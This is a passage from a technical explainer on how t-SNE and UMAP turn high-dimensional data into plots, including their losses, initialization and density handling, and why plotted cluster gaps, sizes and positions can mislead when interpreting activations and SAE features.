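on the page. Distances of 1, 1.41 and 2 in the example then become 1.31, 2.53 and 7.32. The farthest point was twice as far away as the nearest and is now 5.6 times as far. The shifted version of the example has the same affinities, so it leads to the same drawing, in which a ratio of 5.6 would represent a true ratio of 1.015.

The 2010 paper notes that this stretch hardly depends on the shape of the data. It suits clustered data because it widens the gaps, but it may be wrong for a curved sheet. Lee and Verleysen also warn that too low a perplexity can create spurious clusters.

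When two points are far apart in the plot, their affinity is close to 1/d², where d is the distance between them. Doubling all the large distances divides their affinities by about four and leaves the ratios between those affinities almost unchanged, so the ratios give little information about the absolute size of the distances.

Researchers disagree about how much of t-SNE's success is due to the heavy tail. Lee and Verleysen (2011) point to NeRV, a related method that uses Gaussians in the plot and, according to its developers, performs as well as t-SNE. They conclude that shift invariance matters more than the heavy tail. But SNE is also shift-invariant and still suffers from crowding, so shift invariance alone can't explain the wide gaps in t-SNE plots. Lee and Verleysen agree that the heavy tail reinforces the separation between clusters.

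### What the loss penalises

t-SNE scores a plot with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A lower score is better, and the score is zero only if all the affinities match. Some errors raise it more than others. Since the p values and the q values both add up to 1, we can add qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ to each term without changing the total. Each pair then contributes p log(p/q) − p + q, which is never negative.

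If two true neighbours have p = 0.01 but the plot separates them so that q is only 0.0001, they add 0.036 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If they move even farther apart and q falls to 0.000001, they add 0.082, and this amount has no upper limit. A pair of false neighbours with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01 adds 0.0094, and would add only 0.01 even if p were zero. Minimising the loss therefore favours plots that keep true neighbours together, even if some false neighbours end up among them.

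The penalty for a false neighbour also barely depends on how far away it is in the original data. Once p is close to zero, the penalty is just q, so a point from just outside the neighbourhood is penalised about as much as one from the other end of the dataset.

### Attraction and repulsion

To improve a plot, t-SNE computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which moving each point would increase the loss fastest, and moves the points the opposite way. For the point yᵢ, the gradient is

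∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

This moves two points closer together if their affinity is higher in the full space than on the page, and farther apart if it is lower. Böhm and colleagues split the sum into two forces, an attraction from the part with pᵢⱼ and a repulsion from the part with qᵢⱼ.

Attraction acts only between pairs of points with a nonzero affinity in the full space, which in practice means neighbours. Repulsion acts between all pairs and depends only on positions in the plot. The distance between two non-neighbours in the full space therefore has no direct influence on where t-SNE places them.

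The two forces also have different ranges. The attraction between two neighbours is strongest when they are 1 unit apart on the page, and at long range it falls off as 1/d. The repulsion between any two points peaks at about 0.58 units and falls off as 1/d³. Van der Maaten and Hinton consider the attraction's long range an advantage, because it can reunite parts of a cluster that separated early on. Lee and Verleysen (2010) point out that the denominator in the gradient weakens the pull between distant points. This allows t-SNE to tear a continuous surface that doesn't fit on the page, and the tear may look like a boundary between groups.

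If the affinities between two groups are all exactly zero, the groups only repel each other. Moving them apart always lowers the loss, although by less and less as the gap grows. The width of the gap therefore depends partly on when the algorithm stops, and a reader can't convert it into a distance in the full space.

### Early exaggeration and descent

In the original method, the points start at random positions very close to the centre of the page. Many later implementations start from a small PCA plot instead. t-SNE then multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant for the first steps, a phase called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for 50 steps. Modern implementations typically multiply by 12 for 250 steps.

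The exaggerated values add up to 12 while the qᵢⱼ still add up to 1, so the two can't match. The attraction is 12 times as strong as usual and draws neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them. The clumps can then move past one another into a better overall arrangement. When this phase ends, the ordinary loss returns, and the rest of the descent starts from these clumps.

Exaggeration can also remain until the end. Böhm and colleagues tried this with the MNIST digits. Without lasting exaggeration, the ten digits formed separate clusters with little white space between them. With a factor of 4, the clusters shrank, the white space grew, and the similar-looking digits 4, 7 and 9 formed one group and 3, 5 and 8 another. With a factor of 30, all the clusters joined up. The affinities were the same each time, so the white space between clusters depends on the balance between attraction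 and repulsion as well as on the data. Böhm and colleagues found that stronger attraction represents continuous structure better, while stronger repulsion represents separate clusters better and preserves more neighbours.

After early exaggeration, t-SNE continues with gradient descent, repeating small steps that lower the loss. The original implementation took 1,000 steps in all. The loss is not convex, so it can have several local minima, which are arrangements that no small movement improves. Descent usually ends near one of these, and a different random start may lead to another. The loss depends only on distances between points in the plot, so rotating or mirroring the plot doesn't change the loss. The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning, unlike those of a PCA plot.

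Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledge that the non-convexity of t-SNE's loss is a major weakness, but found that the quality of the result varied little between runs. They argue that a local minimum of a suitable loss is often better than the global minimum of an unsuitable one. This is reasonable, but two plots with equally low losses may still arrange their clusters differently.

Their results with digits show that much useful information can survive these steps. They plotted 6,000 digits with a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 images in the dataset to compute affinities, then classified each digit by the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the plot's two coordinates, although t-SNE had not used the labels. The classes were slightly easier to tell apart in the plot than in the full space, which helps to reveal groups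 but also means that a plot can make groups look more separate than they are.

### What each step discards

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can no longer be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian affinities | Squared distances from each point, and its bandwidth | Affinities that add up to 1 for each point | Any constant added to all squared distances, and the true distances of far pairs |
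| Bandwidth from perplexity | Squared distances and the chosen perplexity | One bandwidth per point, which t-SNE then discards | Local density and the overall scale of the data |
| Symmetrisation | The two affinities of each pair | One affinity per pair | Which point counted the other as a neighbour |
| Student-t affinities | Positions on the page | Affinities on the page, with one unit of length everywhere | Proportions between distances, because of the stretch |
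| Kullback–Leibler loss | Both sets of affinities | One score for the whole plot | How far away a false neighbour really is |
| Attraction and repulsion | Both sets of affinities and the current positions | A direction of movement for each point | Distances between non-neighbours, since their repulsion depends only on the page |
| Early exaggeration | Affinities multiplied by a constant, and starting positions | Tight clumps in a rough arrangement | Where the points would have gone without the exaggeration |
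| Gradient descent | The clumps and the ordinary affinities | The finished plot | Whether another arrangement would have scored as well or better |

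## How UMAP builds a plot

UMAP also computes affinities in the full space and then looks for positions on the page that reproduce them. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive the method's formulas from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how spaces are connected. Later work showed that the software minimises a different loss from the one in that paper, and that this difference explains much of how UMAP plots look.

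### Affinities after subtracting the nearest distance

UMAP starts by finding each point's k nearest neighbours. The `n_neighbors` parameter sets k, which is 15 by default. Two points have zero affinity if neither is among the other's k nearest neighbours, so this first step discards all distances except those between neighbours.

For a point xᵢ, let δᵢⱼ be the distance to a neighbour xⱼ and ρᵢ the distance to the nearest neighbour. The affinity is

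v(i→j) = exp(−(δᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

UMAP searches for the scale σᵢ at which the affinities to the k neighbours add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. McInnes and colleagues chose log₂ k because it worked well in experiments.

Suppose k is 3, and one point has neighbours at distances 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3, while another has them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. UMAP subtracts the nearest distance, which leaves 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in both cases. The affinities have to add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, so σ is about 0.135 and both points get affinities of 1, 0.48 and 0.11, even though the first point's nearest neighbour is ten times as far away as the second's. The affinities also don't reflect that the third neighbour is only 6% farther away than the nearest for the first point, but 60% farther for the second. Neighbours at 5, 6 and 8 would get the same affinities too, because σ adapts to the spread.

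t-SNE removes nearly the same information. With a perplexity of 2, it gives the distant neighbours affinities of 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03, and the close ones 0.70, 0.27 and 0.02. They differ slightly because t-SNE cancels a constant added to the squared distances, whereas UMAP cancels one added to the distances themselves.

This distinction hardly matters when distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions. For neighbours at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, UMAP's affinities are 1, 0.44 and 0.14. Adding 100 to each squared distance puts the three distances within 1.5% of each other, but the affinities only change to 1, 0.48 and 0.11. A UMAP plot, like a t-SNE plot, can therefore look much the same whether the contrast between near and far distances is large or tiny.

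The subtraction also gives every point an affinity of 1 to its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is, so an isolated point is linked as strongly to the rest of the data as a point in the middle of a cluster.

### Combining the two directions

As in t-SNE, the affinity from xᵢ to xⱼ usually differs from the one in the other direction. UMAP combines them with

vᵢⱼ = v(i→j) + v(j→i) − v(i→j) · v(j→i)

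If the two affinities were independent probabilities, each for its own link, vᵢⱼ would be the probability that at least one of the two links exists. McInnes and colleagues call this a fuzzy union, after fuzzy sets, in which the degree of membership ranges from 0 to 1.

Two affinities of 0.2 combine to 0.36, and affinities of 0.4 and 0 combine to 0.4. t-SNE's averaging would give both pairs the same value. If the affinity in one direction is 1, the combined affinity is also 1, so an outlier keeps its full link to a dense cluster even if it is not among the nearest neighbors of any point in that cluster.

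### The theory and its guarantees

The subtraction and the scale σᵢ come from an assumption about the data. McInnes and colleagues suppose that the points lie uniformly on a manifold, a possibly curved surface of any dimension. Real data are rarely uniform, so the theory uses a longer unit of distance where points are sparse and a shorter one where they are dense, which deliberately removes differences in density.

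If points are uniformly distributed, balls of equal volume contain about equally many of them, so a ball just large enough to contain a point's k nearest neighbours should have the same volume everywhere. A lemma in the paper shows that, if the metric is constant near a point, the rescaled distance from that point to any other point in such a ball is the ordinary distance divided by the ball's radius. Each point therefore has its own distance scale, and the distance between two points may differ depending on whose scale is used. The fuzzy union reconciles these differences, and a theorem gives a consistent way to translate between finite metric spaces and the fuzzy structures that the union combines.

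None of these guarantees applies to the finished plot. The lemma and the theorem concern how UMAP describes the full space, and even there the software departs from them by replacing the radius with the smoothed scale σᵢ and keeping only links between pairs, although the theory also covers triangles and larger groups. No result in the paper limits how far the plot's distances, cluster sizes or neighbour lists can be from the true ones.

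UMAP usually begins with a spectral layout, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) points out that this layout exactly minimises a weighted sum of squared link lengths, under a constraint that stops all points from collapsing together. Spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a graph into groups, minimises the same kind of sum. The paper's theorem also relates UMAP's later attraction to this sum, but only approximately for UMAP's usual curve and only when neighbours are close on the page. UMAP also adds repulsion, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

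### Drawing the links

UMAP moves the points from their starting positions so that their affinities on the page match the vᵢⱼ. For two points at distance d on the page, the affinity is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a d^(2b))

UMAP chooses a and b so that the curve stays close to 1 up to min_dist, a distance set by the analyst, and then falls off roughly exponentially. With a = b = 1, the curve is the same one t-SNE uses. A smaller min_dist lets points pack more densely. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist "essentially aesthetic", so the tightness of a cluster is partly a choice about appearance.

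A small value of n_neighbors brings out fine detail but tends to break the data into many small pieces, while a large value shows broad structure but loses detail. McInnes and colleagues plotted points drawn uniformly at random from a cube. When n_neighbors was low, UMAP drew structure that came only from random gaps in the sample. They compare this structure to constellations.

The published loss is a cross-entropy, which treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two points are neighbours:

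C = Σ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ)) ]

The first part penalises the plot for separating neighbours, and the second for placing non-neighbours together. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 both for a true neighbour with v = 1 and w = 0.01 and for a false neighbour with v = 0 and w = 0.99. In t-SNE, the penalty for a false neighbour never exceeds its affinity in the plot. In theory, UMAP should therefore be much stricter than t-SNE about false neighbours.

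Calculating the second part for every pair would be slow, so UMAP uses negative sampling. In each pass through the data, it picks each link with a probability equal to its affinity and pulls the two points together. It then draws random points, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from each. These moves shrink to zero over the run.

### The loss that UMAP minimises

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what these random pulls and pushes add up to on average. They found that they don't correspond to any loss at all unless UMAP also pushes the random point away in return. Adding that push hardly changed the plots, and it allowed them to write down an effective loss:

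C_eff = −2 Σ [ vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + ((sᵢ + sⱼ) m / 2n) log(1 − wᵢⱼ) ]

The sum runs over each pair once. Here n is the number of points and sᵢ is the sum of xᵢ's affinities, usually close to log₂ k. The attraction is the same as in the published loss, but the weight of the repulsion has changed from 1 − vᵢⱼ, which is 1 for nearly all pairs, to (sᵢ + sⱼ)m/2n. For 70,000 points and the default settings, that weight is about 0.0003. The false neighbour that would have added 4.6 to the loss now adds about 0.0013, so UMAP in fact penalises false neighbours very little.

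Weak repulsion also makes most of the affinity formula irrelevant. For any pair, the effective loss is lowest when

wᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ / (vᵢⱼ + (sᵢ + sⱼ) m / 2n)

If vᵢⱼ is zero, the target is zero. If vᵢⱼ is 1, 0.48 or 0.11, as in the example with three neighbours, the targets for 70,000 points are 0.9997, 0.9994 and 0.997. To match these targets, UMAP would have to put all linked points almost on top of each other, and a point's nearest neighbour and its fifteenth have nearly the same target. The affinities still determine how often UMAP pulls on each link, but this seems to have little influence on the result. When Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the affinities for cells of the worm *C. elegans*, giving the farthest neighbour on each list the highest value, the plot was similar and slightly more compact.

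In the same experiment, the published loss was about a hundred times as large as the loss on the sampled pairs, and it rose during much of the run while the effective loss fell. The effective loss matched the loss on the sampled pairs almost perfectly, which is strong evidence for the derivation.

Damrich and Hamprecht also tested UMAP on a task that needs no dimension reduction. They drew 1,000 points evenly from a flat ring and used their true positions as the start of a two-dimensional plot. UMAP shrank the width of the ring until it was almost a line. The published loss for this result was 70,235, which is worse than the 62,959 for a layout in which all points are infinitely far apart. Minimising that loss would have been no better, since scattering the points lowers it.

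UMAP also contracted real data in a similar way. In the worm plot, cells of one type formed almost a line, although they varied in two directions in a PCA plot of the same data. Thin threads in a UMAP plot can therefore come from the weak repulsion, so they don't show that the data there vary in only one direction.

Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that UMAP works well because sampling balances attraction and repulsion. Each point has only a few neighbours to attract it but tens of thousands of other points to repel it, so full repulsion would overwhelm the attraction. Some later methods set this balance explicitly. For example, *Deterministic Temporal Embedding for Calcium Imaging Trace Extraction* (2026), which lays out pixels from recordings of brain activity, uses a loss with a weight for balancing the two forces instead of relying on random sampling.

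### From strong repulsion to strong attraction

Böhm and colleagues had already suspected that sampling weakens UMAP's repulsion, and they used t-SNE to examine the effect of weaker repulsion. Varying the strength of lasting exaggeration in t-SNE gave a spectrum of plots, from strong repulsion to strong attraction. UMAP's plots resembled t-SNE plots with an exaggeration factor of about 4, and plots from ForceAtlas2, a method for drawing networks, resembled those with a factor of about 30. As the factor grows without limit, the t-SNE plot approaches the one produced by Laplacian eigenmaps, an older spectral method.

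They compared the distances in the UMAP and t-SNE plots for each dataset. The highest correlation was above 0.94, and for most datasets it occurred at a factor between 4 and 15. They caution that the correlation depends heavily on where each cluster lies, but the plots also looked alike.

An artificial dataset shows how much the choice of factor can matter. Böhm and colleagues placed 20 round clusters in a row in a 50-dimensional space, with only a few links between adjacent clusters. Ordinary t-SNE, started randomly and without early exaggeration, drew 20 separate islands but lost their order. With a factor of 30, the plot recovered the row but made the clusters nearly invisible. Each plot shows a real feature of the data but could mislead a reader who saw only that plot.

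Stronger attraction makes the plot look tighter but preserves far fewer neighbours. On the MNIST digits, ordinary t-SNE kept an average of 34% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours. That share fell to 12% with attraction multiplied by 4, and to 6% with attraction multiplied by 30. UMAP's share was close to that of t-SNE with the factor of 4.

*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) describes a related conflict between separating clusters and preserving large distances. Its method finds the clusters first, flattens each one separately, and then arranges the flattened clusters without distorting them.

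### Why UMAP's clusters look tighter

t-SNE and UMAP differ in several ways, but experiments rule out most of the differences as the cause of UMAP's tighter clusters.

| Difference | t-SNE | UMAP | Effect on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinities in the full space | Gaussian, with a bandwidth from perplexity | Exponential, after subtracting the nearest distance | Small: giving all links the same affinity changes little in either method |
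| Curve on the page | 1/(1 + d²) | 1/(1 + a d^(2b)) | Small: setting a = b = 1 changes little |
| Starting positions | Random or PCA | Usually a spectral layout | Large for the overall arrangement, but UMAP's clusters are tighter even if both methods start from PCA |
| Repulsion | From all points, through the normalising sum | From a few random points for each link | Large: it sets the size of the plot and the white space between clusters |

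Böhm and colleagues tested the effect of repulsion by building a version of UMAP without negative sampling, in which they could set the strength of the repulsion. On the 70,000 digits, a strength of 0.0001 reproduced ordinary UMAP, while 0.01 gave something like t-SNE. A strength of 1, as in the published loss, spread the points out even more than t-SNE does. Damrich and Hamprecht's formula gives nearly the same strength for ordinary UMAP as Böhm and colleagues found. It is about 0.00014, half the strength in the effective loss, because ordinary UMAP lacks the extra push that Damrich and Hamprecht added.

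*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) gives another explanation of the difference, based on contrastive learning, which fits a model by having it distinguish real examples from random ones. Here the real examples are linked pairs. The model's estimate for a pair is wᵢⱼ/Z, where Z is a normalising constant. One contrastive method, noise-contrastive estimation, adjusts Z along with the positions of the points, and in theory its best plot is the same as t-SNE's. Negative sampling instead fixes Z at the number of pairs divided by m.

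For the 70,000 digits, this fixed value is about 7,000n. The corresponding number in t-SNE is the sum of 1/(1 + d²) over all pairs, which was about 100n at the end of Böhm and colleagues' run. Affinities in the plot must be much larger to match UMAP's fixed value, and an affinity increases only when two points move closer together. Linked points therefore end up much closer than in t-SNE, making clusters compact with more white space between them.

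To check this, Damrich and colleagues wrote a version of negative sampling with an adjustable constant. With t-SNE's value, the method's plot of the digits closely resembled t-SNE's. With UMAP's value, it resembled UMAP's, and at still higher values the clusters began to merge. This shows that changing the constant alone can turn one kind of plot into the other. The theory assumes that positions on the page can match the pattern of links perfectly, which Damrich and colleagues call unrealistic, but the experiment doesn't depend on that assumption.

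The tightness of a UMAP cluster also depends on the number of points plotted. UMAP's constant is about 1,000n for 10,000 points and 7,000n for 70,000. Böhm and colleagues found that t-SNE's sum stayed between 50n and 120n across nine datasets, so the gap between the two methods should widen as datasets grow. They also found that UMAP's effective repulsion fell in proportion to 1/n on samples of 10,000 to 70,000 digits. If one UMAP plot shows a few thousand SAE features and another shows a million, tighter clusters in the second are not by themselves evidence that its features are more alike.

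## Distances between clusters, cluster sizes and positions

In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, linked points attract each other, while points in different clusters mostly repel each other. Once a cluster has formed, the loss therefore hardly depends on its position. For example, a t-SNE plot of 10,000 points might contain two clusters of 1,000 points each, with no affinity between them. If the normalising sum is 100 times the number of points, which is typical, doubling the gap between the clusters from 20 to 40 units lowers the loss by only about 0.004. Swapping two clusters may change the loss just as little, and gradient descent rarely swaps them because they would have to pass through other clusters that repel them.

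The large-scale layout therefore depends heavily on the starting positions, the settings, the number of points and chance.

### How the starting positions shape the layout

A circle fits on a page without distortion, so it makes a simple test. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, sampled 7,000 points from a circle and added noise with a standard deviation of a thousandth of the radius. With random starting positions and otherwise default settings, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. Kobak and Linderman then started t-SNE from a PCA plot and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, the spectral method UMAP uses by default to set starting positions. Both starting layouts already showed the circle, and both methods preserved it.

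Random starts cause similar errors in real data. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) ran UMAP on 2,683 human blood cells. From a random start, UMAP split the natural killer cells into two groups on opposite sides of a large cluster of other cells, although the two groups share many neighbours. From the default start, it placed natural killer cells next to T cells, which are often their neighbours in the full space. *Preserving global structure*, a guide for the t-SNE software openTSNE, shows a plot in which points of one colour appear at both the top and the bottom. Starting from PCA reduces the problem.

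How much a plot varies between runs depends on the data and the settings. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE five times at each of two perplexities on points from a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five plots looked identical apart from rotation and reflection.

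Rotating or reflecting a t-SNE or UMAP plot doesn't change its meaning, so whether one cluster is to the left of or above another isn't a fact about the data.

### Gaps between clusters

Wattenberg and colleagues also tested whether t-SNE shows how far apart clusters are. They generated three Gaussian clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another, and ran t-SNE for 5,000 steps at perplexities from 2 to 100. At a perplexity of 50, the plot showed the true spacing well. At lower values, the clusters looked equally far apart. At 100, the plot still showed the spacing well, but it wrongly made one cluster look much smaller than the others.

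They then increased each cluster to 200 points. This time, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result, although the clusters were as far apart as before.

In a cluster of 50, each point has only 49 others in its cluster, so by the definition of perplexity, its affinities can't reach a perplexity of 50 without including points from other clusters. Nearer clusters get more of this outside affinity, which gives t-SNE some information about the spacing between clusters. In a cluster of 200, even a perplexity of 100 can be reached within the cluster, so the affinities between clusters are close to zero and carry almost no information about spacing.

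Most plots of activations have the same problem as the clusters of 200 points. With a perplexity of 30 and clusters of several hundred tokens, tokens in one well-separated cluster have almost no affinity with tokens in another. Raising the perplexity helps only if it exceeds the size of the clusters, and clusters in real data differ in size, so one value may not suit them all.

In UMAP, `n_neighbors` has a similar effect. Coenen and Pearce (2019), in *Understanding UMAP*, projected a 50,000-point 3D scan of a mammoth skeleton into two dimensions. With very few neighbours, the plot lost almost all of the overall shape, and with more neighbours it recovered much of it. With t-SNE, the overall shape began to appear only at a perplexity of about 1,000. They still warn that distances between clusters in a UMAP plot are likely to be meaningless, because UMAP builds its links from local distances.

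A wide gap in the plot can even separate points that are close together in the original data. When Sankaran and colleagues ran UMAP with 50 neighbours on 10,000 points from the mammoth skeleton, it in effect unrolled the chest to flatten it. This spread the left and right shoulders apart, although parts of them are close in the skeleton.

A larger neighbourhood can also reduce some errors while introducing others. In t-SNE plots of 2,000 cells from hydra, a small freshwater animal, Sankaran and colleagues found that a perplexity of 80 exaggerated the gaps between the main cell types. At 500 these gaps shrank, but some cells that were neighbours in the original data ended up on opposite sides of the plot, near its edge.

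### Does UMAP preserve global structure better?

UMAP's early reputation rested partly on the claim that it preserves global structure better than t-SNE, meaning the arrangement of clusters and the large distances between them. In *Evaluation of UMAP as an alternative to t-SNE for single-cell data*, Becht, Dutertre and colleagues recommended UMAP to biologists for its speed, consistency and meaningful organisation of cell clusters. In the 2019 journal version, they supported the claim with two measurements on three large collections of cells, here called Samusik, Wong and Han after the first author of each source study.

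To measure distance preservation, they correlated the distances between all pairs of 10,000 randomly chosen points in the full space with the distances between the same pairs in the plot. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set of distances is an exact linear function of the other. To measure reproducibility, they plotted random subsamples and correlated each point's coordinates with its coordinates in the plot of the whole dataset, ignoring reflections. UMAP did better on both measures. They suggested that UMAP's optimisation may respond to the overall arrangement of the data.

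But their UMAP runs started from Laplacian eigenmaps, while their t-SNE runs started from random positions. Kobak and Linderman reused the published code, kept the other parameters the same, and added the two missing combinations, UMAP with a random start and t-SNE with a PCA start. The collections contained between 320,000 and 820,000 cells, and the reproducibility scores are averages over three subsamples of 200,000 cells.

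| Method and start | Distances: Samusik | Distances: Wong | Distances: Han | Reproducibility: Samusik | Reproducibility: Wong | Reproducibility: Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

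In every dataset, changing the start altered the distance correlation more than changing the method did. With informative starts, UMAP had the higher correlation on two datasets and t-SNE on one. Kobak and Linderman found no evidence that the UMAP algorithm itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE, and they recommend an informative start as the default for both methods.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, and the table doesn't include the reverse pairings. Either method could therefore still have a small advantage. The reproducibility scores for random starts may also be too low. They allow for reflections but not rotations, so a plot that differed from the original only by a quarter turn could score close to zero. Rotation doesn't affect the distance correlations, and they also fell with random starts.

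The evidence is strong enough to reject the original explanation. Coenen and Pearce had also attributed UMAP's better global structure to its theoretical foundations, citing the similarity of its plots from run to run as further evidence. Nearly identical starting positions in each run explain that similarity more simply. Damrich and colleagues later accepted that the starting positions strongly influence global structure in both t-SNE and UMAP.

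### What a PCA start does and doesn't repair

Starting from PCA takes little extra computation, makes the layout more reproducible and often puts clusters in a more sensible order, but the plotted distances are still not a reliable guide to the true ones. The highest distance correlation in the table is 0.70, so true distances account for about half of the variance in plotted distances. For the Han cells, the highest correlation is 0.30, or about 9% of the variance.

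The starting layout can also pass on only what the first two principal components contain, which was 6.6% of the variance for the Wikipedia paragraphs described earlier. Two clusters that differ mainly along the fortieth component start on top of each other, and where they end up depends on small differences in their starting positions and on how they move past other clusters. The plot may therefore be wrong even if it comes out the same every time.

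Whatever the starting positions, the width of the gaps between clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot depends on repulsion, the number of points and when the run stops. Wattenberg and colleagues stopped t-SNE after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps on a simple two-cluster dataset, and the clusters looked like lines or single points. They advise running t-SNE until the plot stops changing, which took fewer than 5,000 steps in that example but may take more in others.

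### Why area doesn't show spread

The affinities in both t-SNE and UMAP leave out density, so points in sparse and dense regions end up with similar spacing. The area of a cluster therefore mostly reflects how many points it contains, though people tend to read a large cluster as a varied one.

Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two Gaussian clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other, and it drew them at about the same size. Sankaran and colleagues did the same test with UMAP, using 500 points in each cluster, standard deviations of 10 and 1, centres 30 apart, 50 neighbours and a `min_dist` of 0.5. The clusters again came out similar in size and density. The data in both tests were already two-dimensional, so the need to fit them into a plane can't explain why the difference in size was lost.

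Nested clusters are even harder to plot accurately. Wattenberg and colleagues generated two groups of 75 points with the same centre in 50 dimensions, one 50 times as tight as the other. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE drew the tight group inside the loose one, but far too large. At a perplexity of 50, the loose group became a ring, which a reader could mistake for a one-dimensional structure. Coenen and Pearce found that UMAP couldn't separate such nested groups, especially in many dimensions.

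A cluster with more points can fill more of the plot even when its points are no more varied. Narayan, Berger and Cho studied immune cells from lung-cancer patients in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization* (2021). In the t-SNE plot, the 9,217 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) from blood filled much more space than the 2,861 from tumours, although the two groups varied about equally. For MNIST, t-SNE and UMAP drew the clusters for the ten digits at about equal size, even though images of the digit 1 vary much less than images of the others.

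If one topic takes up a large region in a plot of SAE features, the autoencoder has probably learned many features for it. Those features may or may not be more diverse than those in a smaller region.

### Adding density to the loss

Narayan and colleagues wrote two extensions that put density back, den-SNE for t-SNE and densMAP for UMAP. Both begin by measuring how far away each point's neighbours are, using a quantity called the local radius:

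R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

This is the average squared distance from xᵢ to the other points, weighted by affinity so that only neighbours count. UMAP's affinities take the place of pᵢⱼ in densMAP. A similar formula, with affinities and positions from the page, gives the local radius R(yᵢ) in the plot. The new loss is

new loss = original loss − λ · corr(log R(xᵢ), log R(yᵢ))

where corr is the correlation over all points and λ sets the weight of the density term. Lowering this loss makes the plot looser where the data are sparse and tighter where they are dense. The term enters only after an initial phase with the original loss, so that clusters can form first.

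Narayan and colleagues compared the logarithms of the local radii in the data and in the plot for 68,551 blood cells. The R², the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains, was 0.052 for t-SNE and 0.704 for den-SNE, and 0.000 for UMAP and 0.712 for densMAP. The high scores for den-SNE and densMAP aren't surprising, since the new loss rewards almost exactly this correlation. But the results were similar when they measured density by counting the points within a fixed distance in the plot, which is closer to what a reader sees, with an average R² of 0.696 for den-SNE and 0.727 for densMAP.

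These figures compare the plot with data that PCA had already reduced to 50 dimensions, which kept only 9.7% of the variance. A good score therefore doesn't show that the plot matches the density in the full space.

The extensions show which regions are denser, but not by how much. Correlation ignores scale, so a cluster that is ten times as spread out as another may look only three times as wide. The plot can also exaggerate a difference in spread. Suppose every point in one cluster has a local radius of 1 and every point in another has a local radius of 4, which makes the second cluster twice as spread out. Adding 100 to all squared distances leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged but turns the radii into 101 and 104, a difference in spread of only 1.5%. The logarithms of the radii still take two values, one for each cluster, so their correlation with the radii in any given plot does not change.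 den-SNE would therefore give both datasets the same plot.

Adding a density term need not make UMAP worse at preserving neighbourhoods. Sankaran and colleagues compared UMAP and densMAP on cells from the worm *C. elegans* and counted fragmented neighbourhoods, in which many neighbours land much farther away than is usual for points at their original distance. densMAP produced fewer of them at every threshold they tried. But it adds no term for the distances between clusters, so those distances are as hard to interpret as in UMAP.

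### Comparing two plots

Researchers often place two plots side by side to show how a representation changes between layers or between checkpoints (saved stages of training). Suppose t-SNE or UMAP is fitted separately to layers 10 and 20. The layer 10 plot shows code tokens at the left edge, next to numbers, and the layer 20 plot shows them in the centre, far from numbers. This difference doesn't establish that the network has moved code away from numbers, because the plots share no coordinate system. It could also arise from a rotation, a different random start or a swap of two clusters.

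Plots of the same data can differ greatly when the starts are random. In Kobak and Linderman's rerun with random starts, the coordinates of subsampled cells correlated at only 0.06 to 0.33 with those of the same cells in the full plot. Before interpreting a difference between two layers, a researcher should therefore plot each layer several times with different random starts. A difference no larger than the variation between those runs is not evidence of a change.

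Starting both plots from PCA reduces the variation between them but doesn't give them shared coordinates. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so one plot may be a mirror image of the other. If the first two components explain nearly equal amounts of variance, a small change in the activations can also swap their order and turn the plot by 90°. Rotating, mirroring and rescaling one plot to fit the other can correct for these differences if both plots show the same inputs, but it can't correct for clusters that are in a different order.

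The settings and the number of points should also be the same, because the effective loss that Damrich and Hamprecht derived for UMAP depends on the number of points.

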